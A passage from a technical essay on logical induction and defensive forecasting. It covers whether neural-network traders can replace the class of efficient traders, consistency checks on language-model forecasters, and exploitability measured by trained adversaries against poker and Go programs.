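A small network can implement this trader. The formula multiplies the ramps by the holdings, which a ReLU network can't do exactly, but the proof still works if the trader buys the smaller of $1-h$ and $L$ and sells the smaller of $h$ and $H$. Eight ReLU units are enough for that. (This network is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers.) The network needs its current holdings as an input because recent prices don't always determine them. If the price has been at $p$ for the last hundred days, the trader may or may not hold a share.

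A larger network can track as many sentences as it has inputs for, and the precision of its weights limits how small a price swing it can detect. Under the architecture-wide guarantee, the prices of those sentences would have to stabilize, apart from small fluctuations. The original theorem covers every sentence in the language.

### Provability induction

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs, and its running time grows with the input $n$. For each $n$, the sentence "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. Running the program would prove it, but that may take far more than $n$ days. A logical inductor still learns to price such theorems near a dollar on the day they appear, a result called provability induction. The result holds for every sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out.

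If the theorem failed for some sequence $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, there would be a tolerance $\varepsilon$ such that $\phi_n$ costs less than $1-\varepsilon$ on day $n$ for infinitely many $n$. A trader could buy a share each time, but its unsettled bets might accumulate. If the deductive process lists $\phi_n$ on day $2^n$, it will have listed only nine of the theorems by day 1,000. A trader that had bought one share a day at 98 cents would have over \$970 at risk.

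The trader in the proof never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. Each day it runs a quick check on its earlier purchases to see which ones the deductive process has settled. It then buys

$$T_n[\phi_n]=\beta_n\,L(P_n(\phi_n)),\qquad \beta_n=1-\sum_{\text{unsettled } i<n}T_i[\phi_i],$$

where the ramp $L$ now climbs from 0 to 1 as the price falls from $1-\varepsilon/2$ to $1-\varepsilon$. Each share costs at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ and will one day be worth a dollar. In every plausible world, the trader's net worth is at least

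$$-1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{i\le n}T_i[\phi_i].$$

This sum must be infinite. If it were finite, after some day all further purchases together would come to less than half a share. The older bets would eventually settle, leaving $\beta_n$ above one half. The next time the price dropped below $1-\varepsilon$, the trader would buy more than half a share, a contradiction. So the trader's gains are unbounded, and it exploits the predictor.

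The profits can come very slowly, though. Suppose again that the proofs arrive on day $2^n$, that every theorem costs 98 cents, and that $\varepsilon$ is one cent. The trader buys on day 1 and can't buy again until day 2, then day 4, day 16 and day 65,536. By then it has made eight cents. Its next bet settles on day $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. The speed makes no difference to the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed these traders for ease of proof and that a clever trader would exploit the market faster.

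A network could easily implement the ramp, and also the limit on unsettled bets if another program kept the accounts. The sequence of theorems is the difficulty, because the proof requires a separate trader for each sequence and each tolerance. There are infinitely many sequences, but a network with finitely many weight settings provides only finitely many traders. The sentences also get longer, because the $n$th one contains the number $n$, so a network with a fixed number of inputs eventually can't take in the whole sentence.

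One could attach a program that writes out $\phi_n$ each day and passes that sentence's price to the network. Provability induction would then still hold for that one sequence, down to the smallest tolerance the weights can express. But the attached program would be identifying the pattern, and someone would have to choose that program in advance.

### Traders that grow with the day

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its closure properties, and both proofs use them. The convergence trader writes out its whole history each day, which takes $3n+2$ equations on day $n$. The provability trader calls another program to get $\phi_n$ and then checks up to $n$ earlier purchases. Each check takes up to about $n^2$ steps, so if the other program takes $n^5$ steps, the total is still polynomial.

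The same argument fails under a flat limit of $n^2$ steps. A sequence that takes $n^2$ steps to write out would require a trader that takes about $n^3$ steps and so is outside the class. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a market built from linear-time traders would lack some of the properties, although the method of combining traders would be the same.

Closure also means the theorem does not depend on checking the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day. If a polynomial-time program can write out $\phi_n$ on day $n$, another can write out $\phi_{2n}$ or $\phi_{n^2}$. A logical inductor therefore learns to price two theorems of the sequence a day.

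Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence one sentence at a time, but a single efficient trader can replace the infinitely many traders this involves. Each day it adds a new sentence to those it watches, and it runs the buy-low, sell-high strategy on all of them with an ever finer grid of values for $p$ and $\varepsilon$. The $j$th of these strategies gets a stake of $2^{-j}$ and can't lose more than that, so the total loss stays below a dollar. If the price of any sentence oscillates forever, one of the strategies gains without limit, and so does the whole trader. The trader still runs in polynomial time, because on day $n$ it has only polynomially many strategies to compute.

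A network of fixed size can't do this. It performs the same amount of computation every day, and it can trade only as many sentences as it has outputs. Networks of a given size aren't even closed under addition, since running two of them side by side generally takes a network twice as large. Suppose $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" both cost 40 cents every day and neither is ever proved. A trader that buys only $\phi$ has unlimited losses in worlds where $\phi$ is false, and a trader that buys only "not $\phi$" has unlimited losses in worlds where $\phi$ is true. Neither exploits the predictor, but their sum gains 20 cents a day in every plausible world.

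Non-dogmatism is another theorem whose trader has to grow. If arithmetic can't disprove a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it does not converge to zero. The trader in the proof buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total, but if the price did converge to zero, it would accumulate unlimited shares, and there would always be plausible worlds in which each was worth a dollar. Each threshold adds a bend to the graph of the strategy, and the number of thresholds grows over time, while a ReLU network of fixed size can produce only a limited number of bends.

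### Stopping the list at trader N

It is unclear whether anyone would notice the loss of these theorems. Kosoy's main opponent in the 2017 exchange where she gave her limit on winnings was a critic named Robert, who posted as IAFF User 240 and had earlier published an essay on Tumblr against the logical induction paper. He agreed that the theorems depend on including every efficient trader, and took this as a reason to doubt their value.

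His argument relies on the fact that TradingFirm admits trader number $k$ only on day $k$. Suppose someone changes the algorithm to stop adding traders after number $10^{100}$. Every price up to day $10^{100}$ stays exactly the same, because the missing traders would not have joined by then. But the paper's proofs no longer apply, since they all assume that the list of traders is complete. Robert pointed out that the theorems describe infinitely many properties and only finitely many would survive, so in a sense "almost all" of them are lost.

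If a change can destroy the theorems without altering any price that anyone will ever see, the theorems can't be the reason to expect good prices. Robert thought that the way the algorithm combines traders might still be useful, but that its success would then depend on the order of the list. The criterion holds whatever the order, even if nonsensical strategies take all the early places.

Kosoy replied that stopping at the first $N$ traders does no disproportionate damage. For a given sequence of theorems and a given tolerance, provability induction needs only one trader. If that trader is among the first $N$, the prices of those theorems still come within that tolerance of one dollar. She agreed that the order of the traders matters, as a prior does in Bayesian inference.

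Robert is right that no finite run of prices depends on the rest of the list. But his count of the losses is too pessimistic, because he assumes each trader enforces only one property. A single trader enforces convergence for every sentence, so the whole convergence theorem survives if $N$ is larger than that trader's number on the list. A similar trader could enforce provability induction for every sequence that a program can write out within $n^{100}$ steps. It would run more and more such programs, give each a small stake, and drop any program as soon as one of its sentences was refuted. Stopping at $N$ would then lose the guarantee only for sequences that take longer to write out, which few people would need.

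But $N$ would have to be enormous. If the combined trader takes 10,000 bits to write down, its number could easily be around $2^{10000}$, or about $10^{3010}$, and it would not place an order before the day with that number. An $N$ of $10^{100}$ would be too small to include it.

Kosoy's reply supports shortening the list of efficient traders much better than it supports replacing the list with a fixed network. The theorems still hold for the shortened list because the first $N$ programs include some that track more sentences every day. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters gives $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ traders, far more than a list of length $2^{10000}$, but none of them ever does more work in a day than it did on the first day.

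### Convergence without a date

Robert also objected to inexploitability itself and to Kosoy's dominance. Both determine whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not how soon the predictor closes the gap that the trader was using. The guarantee is pointwise and not uniform. For each trader there is some day after which its gap stays closed, to within a given tolerance, but there may be no single day that works for all of them, as uniform convergence would require. If the gap used by trader $k$ closes on day $2^k$, every gap closes eventually, but on any given day all but finitely many are still open.

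Writing as IAFF User 240, he thought building an inductor by listing every trader was too much like finding a root of a function by listing all the fractions in an arbitrary order and trying one at each step. The best fraction so far gets as close to the root as one likes, so the method converges, but in his words it is "just trolling you". He contrasted it with Newton's method, which follows the tangent line to the point where it crosses zero and repeats from there. For the square root of 2, starting from 1.5, Newton's method gives 1.4167, then 1.414216, then a value correct to eleven decimal places.

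A result in the original paper supports him about the dates. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can take a theorem and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and always give a day after which the inductor's price for the theorem stays above $1-\varepsilon$. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence $\phi$ is provable, by searching at the same time for a proof of $\phi$ and for a day past the promised date on which the price was still too low. If $\phi$ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below a dollar, so the second search succeeds for some tolerance. No program can decide provability in general, so the dates can't be computed.

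Uniform convergence against all efficient traders cannot be expected, though. If a slow program outputs a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and nothing quick to compute favours one answer over another, a sensible predictor prices each answer at about a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Some trader has the right answer written into its code and can multiply its money by a thousand. Harder questions with more possible answers turn up later, so after any given day some trader can still make a large profit. The most we can hope for is a limit that depends on the trader, like Kosoy's, which restricts how much the trader wins in total but not when.

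This criticism weakens the universal guarantee more than the architecture-wide one. With finitely many weight settings, pointwise convergence is automatically uniform, because the latest of finitely many days works for every setting. Nobody knows which day that is, but the limit on winnings can still be informative, as it was for the network with a thousand parameters. Much of what a fixed network gives up is guarantees about a time that nobody can calculate.

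### Trading time for computing power

The universal guarantee has another advantage, which comes from how an efficient trader's computing time grows. Scott Garrabrant proved in a post, *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders contains another that withstands exponential-time traders. The second inductor consists of the first one's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the $n$th of these days is $2^{2^n}$, and its deductive process is the original one sampled on the same days.

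Suppose an exponential-time trader exploits the sampled prices. It computes its $n$th strategy in at most $c\cdot2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$. A trader for the original market can run this strategy on day $2^{2^n}$ and do nothing on other days. On day $m=2^{2^n}$ the number of steps is $c(\log_2 m)^c$, which is less than a polynomial in $m$ once $m$ is large. The new trader is therefore efficiently computable and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

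Any logical inductor trivially withstands every smaller class of traders, but the converse fails. A market can withstand exponential-time traders on the sampled days and behave so badly on all the others that its prices never converge.

Only the trivial part has a counterpart for a fixed network. A predictor that withstands every setting of a network's weights also withstands any smaller network that the large one can imitate by setting some weights to zero. Sampling the prices on rarer days adds nothing, because the network is no larger on day 65,536 than on day 4. The proof requires a trader that can use the extra time to run a more powerful strategy, and no setting of the network's weights can do that.

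An architecture that grew over time could do better. If the network had $n$ units on day $n$, it would have $2^n$ units on day $2^n$, and sampling on those days could protect the predictor against much larger networks. The architecture would then need a rule for setting the new weights, because choosing them freely each day would again allow infinitely many traders. A natural rule is to have a fixed-length program compute them, but this brings the class back towards the efficient traders that the network was supposed to replace.

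## The view that beating a trader requires no knowledge

Research on defensive forecasting shows that a predictor with advance access to a trader's strategy can always set prices that deny the trader a profit, even if it has no information about the events it is pricing. This is a reason to doubt both of the earlier views, which take a trader's failure to profit as evidence that the prices are good in some respect.

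Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved this in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005) for a series of yes-or-no events. Each day the trader announces a continuous function $S(p)$, the number of shares it will buy at price $p$ (or sell, if the number is negative). The predictor then names a price, the event happens ($y=1$) or doesn't ($y=0$), and the trader gains $S(p)(y-p)$. The predictor chooses a price at which $S$ is zero. If there is none, it sets the price to 1 when $S$ is always positive and to 0 when $S$ is always negative. The trader then never gains, whether or not the event happens, for the same reason as with MarketMaker, which sets many prices at once.

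The argument doesn't depend on how likely the event is, so a predictor with no information about the weather can use it to stop a trader from profiting on rain shares.

### Repeating the last bit

The predictor can also make up the trader itself, out of its own past errors. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey the methods that result and begin with the simplest. Someone has to forecast a series of bits $y_1,y_2,\dots$ and will be judged only on whether the average forecast matches the average bit. Let $e_t=y_t-p_t$ be the error on day $t$, and let $E_t$ be the sum of the errors up to that day. Then

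$$E_t^2=E_{t-1}^2+2e_tE_{t-1}+e_t^2.$$

Suppose the forecaster predicts 1 if the error so far is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term is then never positive, whichever bit comes up, so the squared error grows by at most 1 a day. After $T$ days the total error is at most $\sqrt T$, and the average error at most $1/\sqrt T$.

The rule does better than that. Its first forecast is 0, so the total error after one day is $y_1$, which becomes the second forecast. The total error is then $y_2$, which becomes the third forecast. Each forecast after the first repeats the previous day's bit. The total error after $T$ days is $y_T$, so the average forecast is within $1/T$ of the average bit. No method can guarantee a gap below $1/(2T)$.

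On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, …, this near-optimal rule is wrong every day after the first. A trader that buys one share a day still makes at most a dollar in total, and one that sells one share a day makes nothing. But a trader that buys $1-2p$ shares, where $p$ is the price, makes a dollar every day after the first, because it buys one share when the price is zero and sells one when the price is a dollar.

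Perdomo and Recht describe an even less informative forecaster. It must name a temperature each day, and the actual temperature should stay at or below the named one on 90% of days. If its success rate so far is 90% or less, it names the highest temperature possible. Otherwise, it names one too low ever to occur. Its success rate comes within $0.9/(T-1)$ of 90% without using any temperature measurements.

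### Keeping accounts for many traders

To defend against more traders, the predictor keeps a separate account for each. Let $\Phi(x,p)$ be a list of simple strategies, each giving a number of shares that depends on the day's information $x$ and varies continuously with the price $p$. Perdomo and Recht call these features. Let $G_{t-1}$ be the list of what each strategy has earned before day $t$. The predictor sums up the past in the function

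$$S_t(p)=\Phi(x_t,p)\cdot G_{t-1}=\sum_{s<t}e_s\,\Phi(x_t,p)\cdot\Phi(x_s,p_s),$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and $e_s$ is again the error on day $s$. One can read $S_t$ as the order of a merged trader that follows each strategy in proportion to its past earnings, and does the opposite of any strategy that has lost money.

If $S_t(1)\ge0$, the predictor predicts 1. If not, and $S_t(0)\le0$, it predicts 0. Otherwise $S_t$ is positive at a price of zero and negative at a price of one, so it crosses zero in between, and the predictor finds that price by repeated halving and predicts it. In all three cases $(y-p)S_t(p)\le0$ for both outcomes. Bit prediction is the special case of one strategy that always buys one share, with ties settled in favour of 0.

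The squared length of the list of earnings grows just as the squared error did:

$$\|G_t\|^2=\|G_{t-1}\|^2+2(y_t-p_t)S_t(p_t)+\|\Phi(x_t,p_t)\|^2(y_t-p_t)^2.$$

The middle term is again never positive. If the list $\Phi$ never has length greater than $M$, it follows that

$$\Bigl\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Bigr\|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt T}.$$

A lemma extends this to every trader that combines the strategies with fixed weights $v$. Such a trader's order is $v\cdot\Phi(x,p)$, and the trader can gain or lose at most $M\|v\|/\sqrt T$ a day on average. Perdomo and Recht state the lemma as the claim that no test built from the features can distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses with the forecast probabilities. This property is outcome indistinguishability for a sequence of forecasts.

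This extension multiplies the bound by $\|v\|$, the norm of the test. With $M=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the predictor limits a trader of norm 1 to a cent a day, but a trader of norm 50 only to 50 cents a day. If the second trader deals in one share a day at around 50 cents, it would earn about 50 cents a day by being right every time, so the bound rules out nothing. Limiting it to a cent a day would take 25 million days.

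### Infinitely many traders without a search

In the formula for $S_t$, the strategies appear only in dot products. If a formula $k$, called a kernel, gives the value of those products directly, the predictor never has to write out the strategies, and there can be infinitely many of them. It uses

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}k\bigl((x_t,p),(x_s,p_s)\bigr)(y_s-p_s),$$

so each past error counts according to how closely that day's information and price resemble today's. The same bound then holds for every function $h$ in the space that belongs to the kernel: a trader that buys $h(x,p)$ shares averages at most $M\|h\|/\sqrt T$ a day, where $M^2$ is now the largest value of $k$ when both of its inputs are the same.

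One kernel in the survey covers every trader whose order depends only on the price and has a slope of at most 1. Gopalan and Hu recommend this kind of class for measuring calibration. The kernel also covers traders that react more sharply to the price, but the limit on their gains is looser. For example, a trader that buys one share at exactly 60 cents and tapers off to nothing ten cents either side has a norm of about 4.5, and after 10,000 days the limit on its gains is about five cents a day. If it tapers off within one cent, the norm is about 14 and the limit is about 16 cents a day.

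This is a guarantee against a whole class of traders, and it doesn't require training an adversary. For the network with a thousand 8-bit parameters, guarding against the whole class meant adding up about $10^{2408}$ orders. A kernel adds up infinitely many orders in one step, because the traders in its class are all weighted sums of the same fixed strategies.

The traders that a neural network can represent don't form such a class, since the output depends on the weights of the earlier layers in a more complicated way. But freezing every layer except the last allows the outputs of the last hidden layer to serve as the features. The predictor is then protected against every setting of the final weights, though the limit is looser for larger weights, and it isn't protected against changes in the earlier layers. The method also requires the outcomes of past events, so a sentence that stays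 unproved for years adds nothing to the accounts.

Such a predictor can look quite sensible even though it has no knowledge. Vovk and colleagues ran a kernel method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the share of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began and rose again once the ones began, staying near 50% for a while on the way up.

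### A trader that is retrained every day

The 2005 theorem still holds when the trader is a network that changes its strategy as it learns, because the trader announces a new function each day. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions*, based on a 2006 talk, extends the result to events with many possible outcomes. On each round the trader announces what it will earn, $F_n(y,P)$, for every outcome $y$ and every forecast $P$ that the predictor might make. For each $P$, the expected value of these earnings under $P$ can't be positive. The predictor then chooses $P$, and the outcome follows. Vovk proves that the predictor can play so that the trader's capital never rises, and credits the result to Takemura.

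The proof uses the trader's expected earnings when the forecast is $P$ but the true probabilities are $Q$. These earnings are at most zero when $Q = P$. A minimax theorem then gives a forecast $P^*$ for which they are at most zero for every $Q$. This includes each $Q$ that puts all its weight on a single outcome, so the trader cannot profit from $P^*$ whatever the outcome.

The trader may therefore be a network of any size, retrained every night by any method on the full record of prices and outcomes. If the predictor has the network's current weights before it sets the price, the network never makes money. For a single yes-or-no question, finding the price takes little compute. Halving the price range twenty times, with one run of the network each time, narrows it to a millionth of a dollar.

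The order of moves is essential, as it was with the sentence $\chi$. In a similar example from the statistician Philip Dawid, an event happens exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If the trader has to commit to a continuous strategy first, a suitable defensive forecaster's prices approach 50 cents until a trader with finite precision can't tell whether the price is above or below 50 cents.

The predictor, by contrast, may need unlimited precision. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that a general guarantee for randomised forecasts holds only if their precision keeps increasing. A trader can exploit prices rounded to a fixed number of digits.

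In this arrangement, the predictor usually sets the price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Suppose the network has learned that events of some type happen 70% of the time. It will buy below 70 cents and sell above, so the predictor will set the price at 70 cents. This price is good, but the knowledge in it came from the trader. If the network has learned nothing from training, the predictor sets whatever price the network happens not to trade at, and the network still doesn't profit.

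Vovk traces the idea to Leonid Levin, who showed in 1976 that for any test of randomness in a broad class, some probability distribution passes whatever the outcome. This holds even for a universal test, which is as strict as any other computable test in the class, up to a constant factor. No outcome can refute the resulting forecast, but Péter Gács later proved that no computer can calculate it.

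### Passing a test in ignorance

Economists ran into the same problem when they asked how to tell a real expert from a fraud. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can make calibrated forecasts of rain, whatever the weather does, by choosing the forecasts partly at random.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. If Nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a nearby value, and the error would be small. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which side announces its randomised strategy first, so the forecaster has a strategy that keeps the error small for every sequence of wet and dry days.

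Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this from calibration to almost any test. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and anyone who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence. Foster and Vohra explain that any randomised strategy Nature could use to catch the forecaster is itself a set of probabilities, so if Nature announced it, the forecaster could use it as a forecast. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among good tests is also a good test.

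One way around the theorem is to compare several forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others make a given combination of forecasts. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, since the test depends on the others' forecasts.

### When faking is too much work

Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a strategy for passing the test exists, but doesn't specify how much computation it takes. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that it can take an enormous amount.

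One of their tests reads the sequence of bits as a large number followed by a list of factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below some small $\varepsilon$. Someone who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because events to which they give less than $\varepsilon$ happen less than $\varepsilon$ of the time. But a forecaster that doesn't know the probabilities has to pass on every sequence, including those in which the number is always followed by its correct factors. It must therefore give the correct factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ for every number. Anyone with access to such a forecaster could factor large numbers by drawing about $1/\varepsilon$ samples from its forecasts and checking each by multiplication. If factoring is infeasible, then passing this test without knowing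 the probabilities is also infeasible, even though the test itself runs in linear time.

An ignorant forecaster can pass another of their linear-time tests only if it can solve PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting.

This doesn't help a trader, because a trader has to bet before the factors appear. The factoring test checks them afterwards, which takes only multiplication. To profit from a forecaster's ignorance of the first factor, a trader would have to find that factor itself. If it could, a predictor with access to the trader's strategy could run that strategy and set the price accordingly.

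A trader can still win if it has more computing power than the predictor. Fortnow and Vohra prove that no forecaster can pass every good test that has somewhat more time than the forecaster. Such a test can run the forecaster and construct a sequence in which the forecaster gave each bit a probability of at most one half. Similarly, a trader with enough computing time can exploit any logical inductor.

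### What richer tests force

The usual reply is that an ignorant forecaster can pass each of these tests, but passing many of them together forces its forecasts to be good in specific ways. On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, … the bit-prediction rule was wrong every day after the first. If the predictor has two features, one that buys a share on odd days and one on even days, the rule is to repeat the last bit from a day of the same kind, and it makes only one mistake, on day 2. The predictor still has no knowledge of the series, but its forecasts must now account for the difference between odd and even days.

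The predictor can ignore everything else. Foster and Vohra give the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, in which odd days and even days each alternate between 0 and 1. The improved rule is wrong from day 3 on. The predictor needs features that record the last two outcomes to get this series right.

Perdomo and Recht prove a general result of this kind. When the features are a constant, the price and the day's information, the result compares the predictor with the best linear formula in hindsight among those with weights up to a given size. The predictor's total squared error exceeds that formula's by an amount that grows only like $\sqrt T$. The predictor will therefore forecast the weather well if some such formula does, but the guarantee is worth little if none does. Perdomo and Recht stress repeatedly that the forecasts are only as good as the benchmark they are compared with.

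Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proves a much tighter bound for a finite list of $K$ experts, in which the predictor's total squared error never exceeds the best expert's by more than $\tfrac12\ln K$. The bound holds even if the experts' advice depends on the predictor's own forecast, as long as it is a continuous function of that forecast. With a thousand networks as the experts, the bound is about 3.5, regardless of the number of forecasts. So a predictor that defends itself against a varied population of networks has to forecast nearly as well as the best of them.

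Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on every subsequence of days that any computer program could pick out from past outcomes. No program that compares forecasts with frequencies on such days would then detect a miscalibration. Foster and Vohra point out that this guarantees only that, at some distant time, the forecasts will agree with what has already happened. A stronger property, which they call merging, is that the forecasts eventually agree with what is still to come, and it would require passing uncountably many tests.

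The argument from ignorance therefore weakens the one-trader guarantee most, since that guarantee provides almost no evidence about the predictor's knowledge unless the trader has learned something. A guarantee that covers a whole class of traders shows that the prices already reflect the patterns those traders could profit from.

### Consistency checks on language models

Experiments with language models give some idea of how far removing a known way to profit improves forecasts in practice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of making from the answers. In their market, a bettor who moves the price of a true statement from $p_0$ to $p'$ receives $\ln p'-\ln p_0$ dollars. If a model gives a statement probability $a$ and its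 negation probability $b$, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\Bigr).$$

For answers of 50% and 60%, this comes to about one cent, which the bettor makes by moving the prices to roughly 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues counted anything above a cent as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but they yield almost six cents, because the logarithm makes errors near 0% and 100% lose more money.

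They used ten such checks. One tests whether two phrasings of a question get the same answer. Another, called Cond, tests whether the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ equals the probability of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs made from prediction-market questions.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the bettor's profit with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, on questions whose answers were already known. For Cond, the correlation was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more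 accurate.

They therefore tried making a model more consistent to see if its accuracy improved. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, then answers with the consistent probabilities to which the bettor would move the prices. Its answers can still be inconsistent, because it corrects the answer to each related question separately. If three successive rephrasings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, the corrected answers to the first two are about 55% and 65%. Repeating the correction up to four times reduced the violations further, most of all for negation.

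ArbitrageForecaster did better on the checks used in the correction, but it did not reliably do better on other checks or produce more accurate forecasts. The experiment used only one model and three of the ten checks, but the result is what one would expect if beating a known bettor requires no knowledge.

Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks, and one other, by answering 50% to everything. That answer actually passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only Cond, a longer version of Cond with three events, and a check that splits "$P$ or $Q$" into two exclusive parts. Cond and its longer version are also the checks on which the bettor's profit correlated best with accuracy, for both sets of questions. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for a check to be more informative if an ignorant forecaster can't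 pass it so easily.

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. They suggest training against an adversary, similar to a trained trader, that searches for checks the forecaster will fail. Such an adversary would soon catch a forecaster that always says 50%, but not one that took all its answers from a single coherent work of fiction, because those answers would pass every logical check. Dragonevskiy's experiment guarded against this by also penalising the model for wrong answers on known facts.

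## The view that a failed trader sets only a lower bound on exploitability

Suppose that, after long training, the developers freeze the predictor and put it to use. What matters then is its exploitability, the most that any trader in a stated class could gain from it. Let $G(T,P)$ be what trader $T$ gains from predictor $P$ over a fixed period, with a limit on its stakes (otherwise, doubling every order would double the gain). The exploitability of $P$ relative to a class $\mathcal{C}$ is

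$$\mathrm{Expl}_{\mathcal C}(P)=\max_{T\in\mathcal C}G(T,P).$$

Training searches the class and ends with a single trader $\hat T$, which establishes only that

$$\mathrm{Expl}_{\mathcal C}(P)\ge G(\hat T,P).$$

If the trained trader makes 30 dollars, the exploitability is at least 30 dollars. If it makes nothing, the exploitability is at least zero, which is always true because a trader can decline to trade. A finite version of the architecture-wide guarantee would be an upper bound on exploitability, which a trader's failure to profit doesn't provide.

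Nobody disputes that a trained trader's profit sets only a lower bound on exploitability, but how much this matters depends on how far short of the maximum that profit usually falls. No one has measured this gap for the kind of market proposed here, but researchers have measured it for game-playing programs and image classifiers, where a trained opponent takes the trader's place.

### Freezing the predictor

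MarketMaker and the defensive forecasters see each trader's order before they set a price. A frozen predictor has no such advantage and needs a single pricing rule that works against all traders, including those that people train after studying it. In symbols,

$$\max_T\min_P G(T,P)\ \le\ \min_P\max_T G(T,P).$$

The predictor responds to the trader on the left side of the inequality, and the trader responds to the predictor on the right. Minimax theorems like the one Vovk uses show that the two sides are equal in some games. Even then, prices chosen in response to one trader can usually be exploited by another.

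A rock-paper-scissors player who hears the opponent's move in advance never loses. If that player must then keep repeating the last winning move, a new opponent needs only a few rounds to learn how to win every time.

A predictor that keeps adapting after training avoids this problem only with traders whose orders it can see in advance. In the earlier example, the predictor was adapting all along, but to the buyer rather than the seller of "1+1=3", so the seller profited.

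### Poker programs that would have done better to fold

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has over $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for anyone to calculate the best strategy against a given program. Until 2016, researchers judged programs for this game by playing them against each other. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced local best response, a low-computation substitute for calculating the best strategy.

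This method has access to the program's strategy, which it uses after each of the program's bets to calculate how likely the program was to bet that way with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It updates the probability of each hand, then chooses the action that would win the most on average if nobody bet again. That assumption is wrong, but the method still plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

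Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Winnings are in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Won by local best response, betting in all four rounds | Won when betting only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
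| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

All four programs could lose at least four times as much as a player who always folds. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three.

The two columns differ only in when the method was allowed to bet. A player who may bet in every round can choose to bet only in the last two, so a perfect search would never do worse with the extra freedom. Local best response did much worse because it bet large sums before it had enough information about the opponent's cards. Using the first column alone would have underestimated Hyperborean's exploitability by a factor of eight.

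A fifth program distinguished every possible hand but used only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Limited to the same actions, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, as a trader would against good prices. The loss was due to a poor search, since the true best response in this restricted class, which Lisý and Bowling could calculate exactly, won 90. But the class was too small to include the most damaging strategies. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, local best response won 2,403. A predictor might likewise be almost safe from one trader architecture and lose heavily to a slightly larger one.

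Results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to exploitability. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found the same in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Some of that gap may be luck, because there was only one training run per agent.

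### Go programs that passed the test and then failed it

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from the adversary's moves. It used KataGo's network to predict replies when looking ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

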